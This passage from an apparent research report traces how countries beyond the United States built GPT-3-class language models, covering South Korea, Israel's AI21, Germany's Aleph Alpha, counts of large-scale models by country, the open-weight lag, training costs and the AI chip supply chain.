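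#### EXAONE, KoGPT and HyperCLOVA X

LG and Kakao, two other large South Korean companies, followed later in 2021. LG founded LG AI Research in December 2020 and a year later announced EXAONE, which handled images as well as Korean and English text. The first well-documented EXAONE came in August 2024, when LG released the weights of a version with 7.8 billion parameters. LG trained it on 8 trillion tokens, which implies 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so this small model used more training compute than GPT-3. LG has since returned to larger models. K-EXAONE, from early 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion per token.

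Kakao, which runs South Korea's dominant messaging app, built a much smaller model, KoGPT, with 6 billion parameters. It released KoGPT in November 2021 and let researchers download it. Kakao still builds its own models, but in 2025 it also partnered with OpenAI and put ChatGPT in its messaging app.

In August 2023, Naver replaced HyperCLOVA with HyperCLOVA X, which it used for a chatbot and new search features. It did not publish the parameter count. According to Naver's 2024 technical report, only about a third of the training text was Korean, and the rest was mostly English and code. Naver had evidently concluded that mainly Korean text was too narrow, even for a Korean product. It kept HyperCLOVA's grammar-based tokenizer.

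Naver released the weights of small HyperCLOVA X models in 2025. In January 2026 the South Korean government eliminated Naver from a competition to build a national model because the company's entry used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen. LG remained in the competition. Naver could withstand the setback because its search engine and shopping service had never depended on having the country's best model.

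### Israel: AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1

Yoav Shoham, Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua founded AI21 Labs in 2017. Shoham was an emeritus professor at Stanford, Goshen had founded several companies, and Shashua ran Mobileye, which makes camera systems for cars. AI21 trained its Jurassic-1 model on English text rather than Hebrew and aimed it at the same customers as GPT-3, software developers around the world. In August 2021 it opened its API to anyone who registered, three months before OpenAI dropped its waiting list.

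AI21 could not offer a much better model than GPT-3 with the same amount of compute, so it tried to offer one that was cheaper to run. Lieber and colleagues describe two changes it made to GPT-3's design.

#### Fewer, wider layers

Jurassic-1 Jumbo has 76 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, but each is wider. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, 13,824 for Jurassic-1 and 12,288 for GPT-3. In this kind of network each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, so that:

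**parameters in the layers ≈ 12 × layers × width²**

The formula gives 174 billion for both models. AI21 spent the same number of parameters on a different shape.

AI21 based its model's depth and width on a theory that some of its researchers had published in 2020. According to the theory, extra depth helps only if the network is also wide enough, so about 80 layers is best for a model of GPT-3's size. AI21 chose 76 because the layers had to divide evenly among groups of chips.

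Chips can do the calculations within a layer at the same time, but they must finish one layer before starting the next, so a shallower network has fewer stages to run in sequence. In AI21's tests on identical hardware, the new shape made training only 1.5% faster per step, processing queries in batches 7% faster, and generating text up to 23% faster. Generation gained most because a model writes one token at a time and must run through every layer for each one.

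#### A larger vocabulary

AI21 gave Jurassic-1 a vocabulary of about 256,000 entries, five times as many as GPT-3's, and let single tokens span several words, such as "Higgs boson" or "bank accounts". The same English text needed 28% fewer tokens, which by itself made the model up to 1.4 times as fast. AI21 estimated that the vocabulary and the shallower network together made it nearly 1.8 times as fast in the best case. This speedup applied to every query a customer sent, so it mattered more to a company selling API access than a one-time efficiency gain in training would have.

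Jurassic-1's larger vocabulary takes up 3.6 billion parameters, 2% of the model, compared with about 0.6 billion in GPT-3. This accounts for nearly all of the 3 billion parameters that Jurassic-1 has over GPT-3.

Shorter token sequences also leave room for more worked examples in a prompt. Lieber and colleagues tested this on two text-classification tasks, using only their smaller model of 7.5 billion parameters. Accuracy kept rising even after they added more examples than GPT-3's input could hold.

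Jurassic-1 Jumbo predicted text better than GPT-3 on 16 of 19 collections from the Pile, a public dataset, with wide margins for e-mails, mathematics problems and program code. AI21 had also trained the model on public sources, so training on similar text may explain part of its lead. The two models tied on the question-answering tests.

AI21 trained the model on more than 800 GPUs "over many months". At the speed in Nvidia's published estimate for GPT-3, that many A100s would have taken about six weeks. AI21 may have used older chips, or its figure may include preparation and interruptions, which Lieber and colleagues mention among the difficulties. The start-up still matched GPT-3 within 15 months of that model's publication, having raised only tens of millions of dollars by then.

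#### Four changes of direction

Matching GPT-3 did not give AI21 a lasting business, although the company raised a lot of money. Orbach (2026), in *After layoffs of more than 60% of the employees*, puts the total since 2017 at about $636 million. Google, Intel and Nvidia took part in the last large round, which raised $300 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. But Google also competed with AI21 in language models, and from 2023 Meta was giving away models that could do much of what AI21 sold.

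In *We went through five stages of grief in an hour*, an interview with Shoham and Goshen in the Israeli newspaper Globes, Gilad (2026) counts four changes of business focus at AI21. The company's products give an idea of what they were. It sold a writing assistant called Wordtune, then access to the Jurassic models. In 2024 it released the weights of Jamba, a mixture-of-experts model designed to handle long documents efficiently, and in 2025 it turned to software that coordinates multi-step work for businesses.

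In December 2025 the Israeli press reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy AI21 for $2 billion to $3 billion. The following May, AI21 instead announced that it would cut its staff from 180 to 70 and focus on a new activity. It also signed an agreement worth tens of millions of dollars with Nebius, which rents out AI computing power. By November, according to Gilad, Nvidia had embraced AI21's newest product.

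Shashua left AI21 and its board in July 2026, but Shahaf (2026), in *Amnon Shashua*, quotes him as saying that he had left three or four years earlier and had only now made it formal. If so, his attention had moved elsewhere at about the time ChatGPT appeared, well before the layoffs. He co-founded another AI company, doubleAI, in late 2023. Orbach reports that it has since raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation above $1 billion, so a lack of money for AI in Israel does not explain AI21's decline.

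### Germany: Aleph Alpha's Luminous

Jonas Andrulis, who had worked on AI at Apple, co-founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. The company wanted to sell to European companies and government agencies that would not send their data to the United States. It trained its Luminous models on English, German, French, Italian and Spanish text, in sizes of 13 billion, 30 billion and 70 billion parameters. It announced a larger model, Luminous-World, as "coming soon" but never released it.

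#### Was Luminous as good as GPT-3?

In February 2023 Aleph Alpha published tests of its 70-billion-parameter Luminous model and said they showed it was competitive with models more than twice its size. The company compared the model with GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM on 16 tasks without worked examples, and with GPT-3 alone on another 12.

| Average score | Luminous (70 billion) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B | BLOOM |
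|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 core tasks | 53.4 | 53.7 | 52.2 | 49.3 |
| All 28 tasks | 49.3 | 48.7 | not tested | not tested |

The company ran the tests itself, on its own model and on GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which is a reason for caution. But it used public testing software and published every score, so others could repeat the work. The setup also affects the scores. GPT-3 scored 40.9% on the TriviaQA general-knowledge questions here and 64.3% in OpenAI's own test, so such scores are useful only for comparing models tested under the same conditions.

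The results on the 16 core tasks support the claim. Luminous was better on nine and GPT-3 on seven, with many gaps of a point or less. Luminous's small lead over all 28 tasks is much weaker evidence because it depends on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Luminous scored 65.4% on it and GPT-3 39.5%. Without MRPC, GPT-3 leads 49.1 to 48.7. Answering "yes" to every MRPC question would score about 68%, so neither model showed any skill at the task. On several of the other added tests, both models did little better than guessing.

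Independent evidence also supports parity between Luminous and GPT-3 on English tests. Stanford's HELM project, in its own tests, placed the largest Luminous somewhat above the original GPT-3. The training figures are also consistent with parity. Luminous used less compute but had nearly five times as many tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's equation for prediction error gives almost the same value for both models, 1.98 for Luminous and 2.00 for GPT-3. The equation assumes that both models learned from similar text, which favours Luminous because some of its text was not English.

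Aleph Alpha reported that Luminous improved from 53.4 to 56.5 when given five worked examples, but gave no such figures for GPT-3, whose main attraction was learning from examples. The tests were also in English, so they could not show whether Luminous was better in German, the most obvious reason for a German customer to choose it.

The larger problem was that the comparison used the original GPT-3 from 2020. That model was nearly three years old, and matching it, as Luminous had, was no longer much of an achievement. OpenAI had since released ChatGPT and sold improved versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which ranked far above Luminous on HELM. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was the same size as Luminous, had outperformed GPT-3 almost a year earlier, and a much smaller LLaMA model did so on most tests in the same month as Aleph Alpha's announcement.

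The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, has questioned whether Luminous was ever a functioning model and suggested that Aleph Alpha might have built it on another provider's service. HELM's results show that Luminous worked, and the Index offers no evidence that it was built on another provider's service. Still, the doubt shows how little Aleph Alpha had published about its most important product.

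#### The turn away from large models

In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced funding of more than $500 million, which would have made it one of Europe's best-financed AI companies, but much of this was research grants and future orders. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the company's total venture funding at about $126 million. A Chinese financial news report, CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), gives its 2023 revenue as under €1 million.

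Andrulis said in 2024 that having a European language model was not enough for a business. The European Open Source AI Index quotes him as saying, "It doesn't justify the investment." Aleph Alpha moved to software that helps organisations install and use AI models, including other companies' models. Its next language model, Pharia-1, had 7 billion parameters, a tenth as many as Luminous. Aleph Alpha said Pharia-1 matched the latest open-source models of that size and stressed that its training complied with European copyright and privacy law. The company also released its training code.

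Aleph Alpha continued its research and in 2025 presented a design that works without a tokenizer, as a way to adapt models to other alphabets, rare languages and technical vocabulary. The company argued that existing models can learn efficiently only from text that resembles their original training data. Naver had dealt with a similar problem by building a special tokenizer for one language. Without a tokenizer, developers would not have to repeat this work for every language. In October 2026 Aleph Alpha released Kolibri, a model for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

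No German company has built a direct successor to Luminous, but a research consortium has since trained Soofi S, a new German-language model. Ermisch (2026) reports that its training used up to 1,024 chips at a Deutsche Telekom data centre and 27 trillion tokens, about 46 times as many tokens as Luminous.

#### The merger with Cohere

The Toronto developer Cohere announced a partnership with Aleph Alpha on 24 April 2026. Fortune (2026) presented it as part of an effort by "middle powers", including Canada and Germany, to offer alternatives to American and Chinese AI. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, described the company's work as "specialized" language models for Europe in the official announcement, Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*. Schwarz Digits belongs to Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and was already an investor in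 Aleph Alpha.

The two companies signed the merger agreement on 16 September. The combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Heidelberg will become a research centre. Deutscher reports a combined value of $20 billion and a planned investment of €500 million from Schwarz Group. The merger is closer to a takeover because Cohere is much larger. Cohere alone had been worth $7 billion a year earlier and had revenue of $240 million in 2025.

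Cohere and Aleph Alpha's agreement still needed regulators' approval when they signed it (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). It has probably closed since, because Cohere wrote on 13 November 2026 that it had completed four acquisitions that year, including Aleph Alpha. Cohere did not give a closing date.

The company is centred in Canada. The Canadian government agreed in October to invest up to $1.14 billion in Cohere (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value*). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Cohere planned to keep its headquarters in Canada. Under this report's rule, Luminous remains a German model, but the merged company's future models will most likely count as Canadian.

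### A platform company compared with start-ups

Both start-ups could pay for a training run as large as Naver's. AI21 used about twice as much compute for Jurassic-1 as Naver did for the documented version of HyperCLOVA, and Aleph Alpha used about 1.7 times as much for Luminous. Their disadvantage compared with Naver appeared later, because GPT-4 took far more compute than GPT-3, and a start-up would have had to pay for a run on that scale before knowing whether customers would come. Meanwhile, the price it could charge for a model of GPT-3's ability was falling towards the cost of running one, because Meta and others had made such models free to download.

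A model that was good only in Korean was still valuable to Naver, whose users wrote much of the training text and whose own services could use the model. AI21 had chosen the world's most competitive market, English-language text generation for developers, and its rivals' progress soon outweighed its savings in running costs. Aleph Alpha had a better-protected market in European government and industry, but its customers wanted working software and legal certainty more than a German-built model.

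A platform business does not guarantee a strong model, as Kakao's decision to use ChatGPT shows. Start-ups can also last if they raise enough. France's Mistral AI, founded two years after Jurassic-1 appeared, raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, according to CFi.CN. That round alone was more than twenty times the total venture funding Aleph Alpha had raised.

Cohere and Aleph Alpha are now moving closer to Naver's position by attaching themselves to Schwarz Group, a large company that earns its money from supermarkets. Schwarz also owns a cloud service, STACKIT, which will supply computing power to the merged company. Schwarz is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips, nearly a hundred times as many as Naver used to train HyperCLOVA.

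## How concentrated was development, and has it spread since?

By the end of March 2024, American organisations had built 43 of the 81 known AI models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute. China had built 19, the United Kingdom six, and other individual countries ten. The remaining three were international collaborations. Chinese developers have since overtaken American ones in the number of such models, but the strongest models are still American.

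### The count of April 2024

Rahman and colleagues traced these 81 models to 18 countries, but that count overstates how widely development was spread. Only ten models were built entirely within a single country other than the United States, China or the United Kingdom. Models built within one country therefore account for at most 13 of the 18 countries, and at least five countries took part only through joint projects. Companies working without universities or governments built 71 of the 81 models. Most of the 81 were language models, but seven used no text.

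Rahman and colleagues started their search from leaderboards, because the models trained with the most compute tend to score best. They checked the top model on every test with more than 100 submitted results in Papers With Code, a catalogue of machine-learning research. They also went through large models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading weights. To find models that the English-language press had missed, they ran three to six keywords through search engines in each of 15 languages and read the first 100 results. They found many models they had not known about by searching in Chinese for terms such as "trillion parameter".

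This method works badly for companies that publish little about their models. ByteDance's Tako chatbot, for example, almost certainly did not run on GPT-4, but outsiders could not tell how much compute had been used to train the model behind it. A laboratory may also train a model and never announce it. The largest known gap was a group of 86 models, listed separately, that may have passed 10^23 FLOP but whose developers had published too little to confirm it. This group included Anthropic's Claude 3 and was larger than the group of confirmed large-scale models. Including it moved Anthropic and Alibaba up the ranking of developers but left the ranking broadly similar.

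The article's summary gives 11 as the number of models that passed the threshold in 2020, but its results section gives two, which is correct. The article names only Google's chatbot Meena and GPT-3, and Epoch AI's later data show one model added in January 2020, one in May and no more until June 2021. The running total in those data, which starts in late 2019, doesn't reach 11 until December 2021.

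### What later data changed

Epoch AI has kept adding older models to its data as well as new ones. A later version lists 453 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP up to early September 2025. The published table adds each country's count to those of the countries before it, as in a stacked chart, so individual country figures have to be calculated by subtraction. The values are also slightly smoothed and may be off by one or two.

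For the period that Rahman and colleagues covered, the later data give a very different picture:

| Developer's country | Count of April 2024 | Later data, to end of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 63 |
| China | 19 | 65 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 6 |
| Multinational | 3 | 33 |
| Other | 10 | 33 |
| Total | 81 | 200 |

The new total exceeds the 167 models found in the original search, even though those included unconfirmed ones. China's count more than tripled, so the American majority in the April 2024 count partly reflected which models Epoch AI had found by then. The American figure is also uncertain because Epoch AI seems to have moved many older models into the multinational category, probably including some of Google's. If every multinational model were counted as American, the American share for this period would be 48%.

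The original picture holds up better for the years before ChatGPT:

| Released | China | United States | Multinational | United Kingdom | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 to 2022 | 4 | 12 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 44 |
| 2023 | 45 | 38 | 12 | 1 | 23 | 119 |
| 2024 | 58 | 59 | 25 | 3 | 21 | 166 |
| January to early September 2025 | 62 | 42 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 124 |

By the end of 2022, China had built only four of 44 models. Its rise came in 2023, during the rush to build chatbots. The share of the "other" countries fell from 19% in 2023 to 7% in 2025. That fall may shrink as Epoch AI finds more models from small developers, as it did for earlier years. But in the data so far, development has spread from the United States to China much more than to the rest of the world.

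The text beside Epoch AI's table still attributes over half of all models to the United States, which the table no longer supports. It also attributes 42 to the United Kingdom, but the table lists nine. Joint projects probably explain the difference. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026), which uses the same source, can count a model once for each country where its authors work.

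For 2025, the most recent full year in print, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses Epoch AI's data to count 164 "frontier" models, 79 of them Chinese and 68 American. The label is misleading, because that is far too many models for Epoch AI's top-five definition of a frontier model. Akimitsu's totals for 2022 to 2024 are 30, 121 and 168, which nearly match the 31, 119 and 166 models above 10^23 FLOP in Epoch AI's data, so the sample is almost certainly the large-scale set. It shows that Chinese developers released more models above a low threshold, not that they led at the frontier.

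Akimitsu also calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is:

**index = 10,000 × (share₁² + share₂² + share₃² + …)**

Model development became more concentrated by country between 2023 and 2025, although many companies were still competing in 2025. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a country that built every model would score 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized countries that would produce the same score. The index was 2,977 in 2023, equivalent to 3.4 countries. In 2025, when China had 48% of models and the United States had 41%, it was about 4,040, equivalent to 2.5 countries. Measured by company, the 2025 index was only about 490, equivalent to about 20 equal-sized developers.

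Akimitsu finds just 23 models for January to July 2026, and rightly treats the figure as provisional. Developers are unlikely to have cut back so sharply. A model is counted only if someone can estimate its training compute, and the largest companies now publish little that would help with such an estimate.

### Why the count and the lead differ

A fixed threshold becomes easier to pass every year as chips improve. GPT-3, the largest language model of its day, used not much more than the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in 2025, used about 4,600 times the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough for a phone, also passes it, and so counts as much towards China's total as Grok-3 does towards America's. A company that releases its models in many sizes, as Alibaba does, can add several to the total in a day. Epoch AI has pointed out that rules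 based on such thresholds will cover a growing number of models unless regulators raise the threshold over time.

Raising the threshold a hundredfold changes the ranking. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated total. With Google's models counted as American, the shares are:

| Group | Models | United States | China | Others |
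|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP, to September 2025 | 453 | 33%, or 47% with all multinational models | 37% | 15% |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, to mid-2025 | 33 | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Estimated above 10^26 FLOP, to mid-2025 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Seven American companies built 26 of the 33 models, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, built 19. Zhipu built two of the four Chinese models, ByteDance built one, and Huawei built Pangu Ultra, which used about 220 times as much compute as PanGu-α. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Claude is speculative. Grok-3 used about 13 times as much compute as the largest Chinese model on the list.

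The strongest public models of December 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so at the very front the American share is still 100%.

These compute figures somewhat exaggerate the American lead in ability. Epoch AI estimated the compute of several closed models from their test scores. When it checked the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 4.6 times the true figure for DeepSeek-V2 and nearly twice the true figure for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Both models scored better than their compute would suggest, so their developers had used limited compute well.

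The ranking of countries also changes with how models are weighted. Stanford HAI counts "notable" models, a label based on factors such as record test scores, citations and number of users. By that count the United States led China 50 to 30 in 2025, while China led 79 to 68 in models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of Epoch AI's notable models, so larger models count for more. The United States and China together account for nearly all of that compute. The totals leave out models without a compute estimate, including some of the largest.

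Chinese models can be used more than American ones even when China isn't in the lead. Akimitsu reports that Chinese models handled about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American models 33%. OpenRouter lets programmers switch easily between many developers' models, so it attracts customers who compare prices. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

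The lead of proprietary models over open-weight models is easiest to express in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. An open-weight model's lag at release is the time between the first day a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as well and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The lag then grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

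On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight models from China and the United States stood as follows:

| Model | Developer | Score | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 337 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 323 | 175 days | 177 days |

The lag at release shows no clear trend. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The United States leads because of companies that keep their weights private, but China is about three months ahead among models that anyone can download.

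Raschka compares open models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Chinese companies also sell closed models, and if one of those models scores higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's lag on this index is shorter than 93 days. But the index covers only public models. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. If American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their models, their lead in training models is longer than their lead in releasing them.

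On most other general measures, open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, which combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software and so has an interest in reporting a small gap, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. In Artificial Analysis's ranking of 1 September, which Mozilla reproduces, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

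The gap is wider on some tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures only cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public questions but eight to ten months on secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the secret tests are probably the better guide. Three months therefore looks like the low end of the plausible range.

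The measured gap also depends on the date of the comparison. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, rescales scores so that the best result in each period equals 100. On that scale, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about seven months earlier. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1, released only a month after V3, was 130 days behind.

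The same lag in months can also mean a larger or smaller gap in ability, depending on how fast models improve. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the lagging models can. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about three. Chinese models could therefore fall further behind in ability even if their lag in months didn't grow.

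### South Korea, Israel and Germany

South Korea, Israel and Germany each produced at least one model that passed the threshold, including HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1 Jumbo and Luminous respectively, but the counts don't list these countries separately. Rahman and colleagues searched in Korean, Hebrew and German, but their published totals group all three countries' models in an "other" category of ten. The later data also group them under "other", which there contains 61 models.

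South Korea has since done best of the three, with five notable models in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, behind only the United States and China. That is a tenth of the American total, and the count does not show that any of the five was close to the state of the art.

None of the 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP came from South Korea, Israel or Germany. Outside the United States and China, only France and Saudi Arabia produced any, with two from Mistral AI and one from the oil company Aramco. The Israeli company AI21 would have needed about 31 times the compute it used for Jurassic-1 to reach 10^25 FLOP, and more than 1,400 times as much to match Grok-3.

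## What kept others out, and who controls the computing power now?

In case studies for Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier concluded that the cost of computing power was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. A model of GPT-3's size is now cheap to train, but a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and American companies own most of the chips that could train one.

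### Nine case studies

Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models. For each, he recorded the training compute, its cost, the size of the core team and how well the model performed against GPT-3. Most of the figures are his own estimates, and he gave the important ones a range he was 90% sure contained the true value. Seven of the nine met his definition of "GPT-3-like", meaning a dense model that predicts text and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. The other two were clearly weaker, but he found them interesting for other reasons.

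By his estimate, computation cost the average project 16 times as much as salaries, counting trial and error, and 31 times as much as gathering GPT-3's raw text. The ranges are wide (3 to 81 times for salaries, 7 to 97 times for text), but computation was the largest expense even at the low end. Most of the methods were free because developers had published them.

Salaries are a poor measure of how much expertise mattered, since people take years to gain the right experience. Cottier thought a core team needed at least two years of combined practice in training models with billions of parameters. A team with more money could succeed with less skill. With a total compute budget of $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the people and hardware to reproduce GPT-3. With $10 million, a team could afford some failed runs and less efficient training, and about four people with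 two years of combined experience would be enough.

Cottier mostly studied projects that produced a model, so his evidence largely leaves out organisations that gave up because of the price and published nothing. The history of GLM-130B supports his ranking, because the Tsinghua group had a design and a team but spent more than four months looking for chips. Google and DeepMind were the exceptions, because they had the means and were held back only by doubts about the value of such a model.

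### Why the cost fell

Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and for OPT-175B, Meta's copy of it two years later, are:

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (5 to 33 million) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3 million) |
| All computation, including trial and error | $49 million (15 to 130 million) | $6 million (4 to 10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

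Better chips were a large part of the sevenfold fall. Cottier puts the advantage of Nvidia's A100 over the older V100 at up to six times, but Narayanan and colleagues' estimates of GPT-3's training time on the two chips imply that one A100 did the work of about three V100s. If the gain was closer to three, much of the saving came from something other than better chips.

Free software was one source. OpenAI had not released the programs it used to train GPT-3, and Nvidia's engineers filled that gap with Megatron-LM, which Meta, AI21 Labs and BigScience all built on. Meta also knew from the start that the design would work, but this seems to have saved it little trial and error. In total, GPT-3 took about four times as much computation as its final training run, and for OPT-175B the ratio was still about three and a half.

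Meta could have saved more by using DeepMind's Chinchilla method, which Cottier calculates would cut the cost of matching GPT-3 to about a third. Meta kept GPT-3's proportions because it wanted a faithful copy.

### How models like GPT-3 spread

Until May 2022, developers got models of this kind by making small changes to an existing design and training the result themselves, which Cottier calls incremental research. He counts nine such models, including Gopher, HyperCLOVA, Jurassic-1 Jumbo and Yuan 1.0, and none of their developers made the weights widely available.

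Replication was much rarer. Cottier defines it as training a model of the same design from scratch and coming within 2% of the original's test scores. He knew of only two attempts to replicate GPT-3. Meta succeeded, but EleutherAI, an independent research collective, got only as far as the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, even though the cloud company CoreWeave gave it free computing power. CoreWeave was just starting up and wanted someone to test its hardware.

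The release of OPT-175B made open publication the main way to get access to large language models like it. Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could now obtain its weights, far more than had ever trained such a model.

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper encouraged competitors more than its withholding of the weights slowed them. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that sped up development, ahead of donated computing power and free software. He estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six months (range 1 to 18) to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it. He also describes a "diffusion cascade", in which a leading developer withholds a model but others publish datasets, smaller models and training software that eventually make an equivalent much easier to build.

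### Which of Cottier's judgements held up

Cottier attached probabilities to several of his conclusions, so we can check them four years later. His forecast that the leading developers would become more secretive came true within months, with the release of GPT-4.

He was 85% confident that, in GPT-3's first two years, nobody had built a comparable model without a well-funded AI company taking part. Records from that period fit this claim, as Hugging Face took part in BigScience and Zhipu in the Tsinghua group's work. The pattern weakened in 2023, when a state-funded research centre in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B, although it rented the chips from Amazon.

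Cottier also expected models as capable as GPT-3 to spread faster than new leading models. Meta's LLaMA confirmed this in early 2023, and much smaller downloadable models have confirmed it since.

His estimate of the cost of running models now looks too low. He estimated that the computation for the largest practical deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost $2.6 million, or 20% of the cost of developing the model. He was still working on the study in mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. By 2025 OpenAI had around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that serving them took about half of the company's computing power.

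Cottier argued that governments should focus on the training stage because deployment had a low cost, but that argument is weaker now. A shortage of chips can also limit how many customers a developer serves, and therefore how much it earns to pay for the next model.

### What a leading model costs now

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the cost of their training runs, but the compute estimates allow a rough calculation. xAI's Grok-3, from 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 1,500 times as much as GPT-3. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Suppose the chips reached 40% of that speed and cost $2 an hour to rent:

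**4.6 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 320 million chip-hours ≈ $640 million**

With speeds of 30% to 50% and prices of $1.50 to $3, the estimated cost ranges from about $400 million to $1.3 billion. The central estimate is more than 50 times Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final run. It excludes failed runs and experiments, which quadrupled GPT-3's cost.

Runs in 2026 have probably cost more, though nobody outside the companies can say how much. As an illustration, half a million H100s working for 100 days would cost $2.4 billion at the same price. OpenAI could have supplied that many from its own capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. (An H100-equivalent is a unit that converts other chips into the number of H100s with the same performance.)

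These sums shut out most of the companies that competed in 2021. AI21 Labs' total funding to date would pay for one training run on Grok-3's scale and nothing else. Aleph Alpha's total venture funding would have paid for a fifth of one. Naver could have found the money, but a single attempt would have cost about a tenth of its 2021 revenue.

Training a model somewhat behind the leaders costs far less. At the same rental price, GPT-3's training computation would now cost about $440,000, which many universities and small companies could pay. The largest Chinese model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list used about a thirteenth of Grok-3's compute, worth about $50 million. More organisations can therefore build a useful model now, but only a handful can pay to compete for the lead.

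The leading laboratories use only part of the world's supply of AI chips. Stanford HAI (2026) puts global capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, ten times OpenAI's share, and Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to other uses. But annual capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, and a new entrant has to outbid the companies behind it for chips, buildings and electricity.

### From chip design to cloud rental

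No country makes an AI accelerator alone. Nvidia's engineers in the United States design the circuits with specialised software. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon using extreme-ultraviolet light machines from ASML in the Netherlands. South Korean and American companies supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. TSMC then joins processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging. The finished accelerators go into servers in data centres, where the owner uses them or rents them out.

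Akimitsu gives the leading suppliers' share of each step:

| Step | Leading suppliers | Share | Main country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Top three companies | 74% | United States |
| AI accelerators | Nvidia | 86% | United States |
| Extreme-ultraviolet printing machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | Taiwanese factories | 92% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | about 57% | South Korea |
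| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | Taiwan |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 63% | United States |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | Chinese refineries | 99% | China |

These shares are not equally reliable. The cloud figure measures revenue from all cloud services, so it is only a proxy for AI capacity. Nvidia's share is also smaller than 86% when Google's and Amazon's own chips are counted. Stanford HAI puts it at just over 60% of the world's AI compute.

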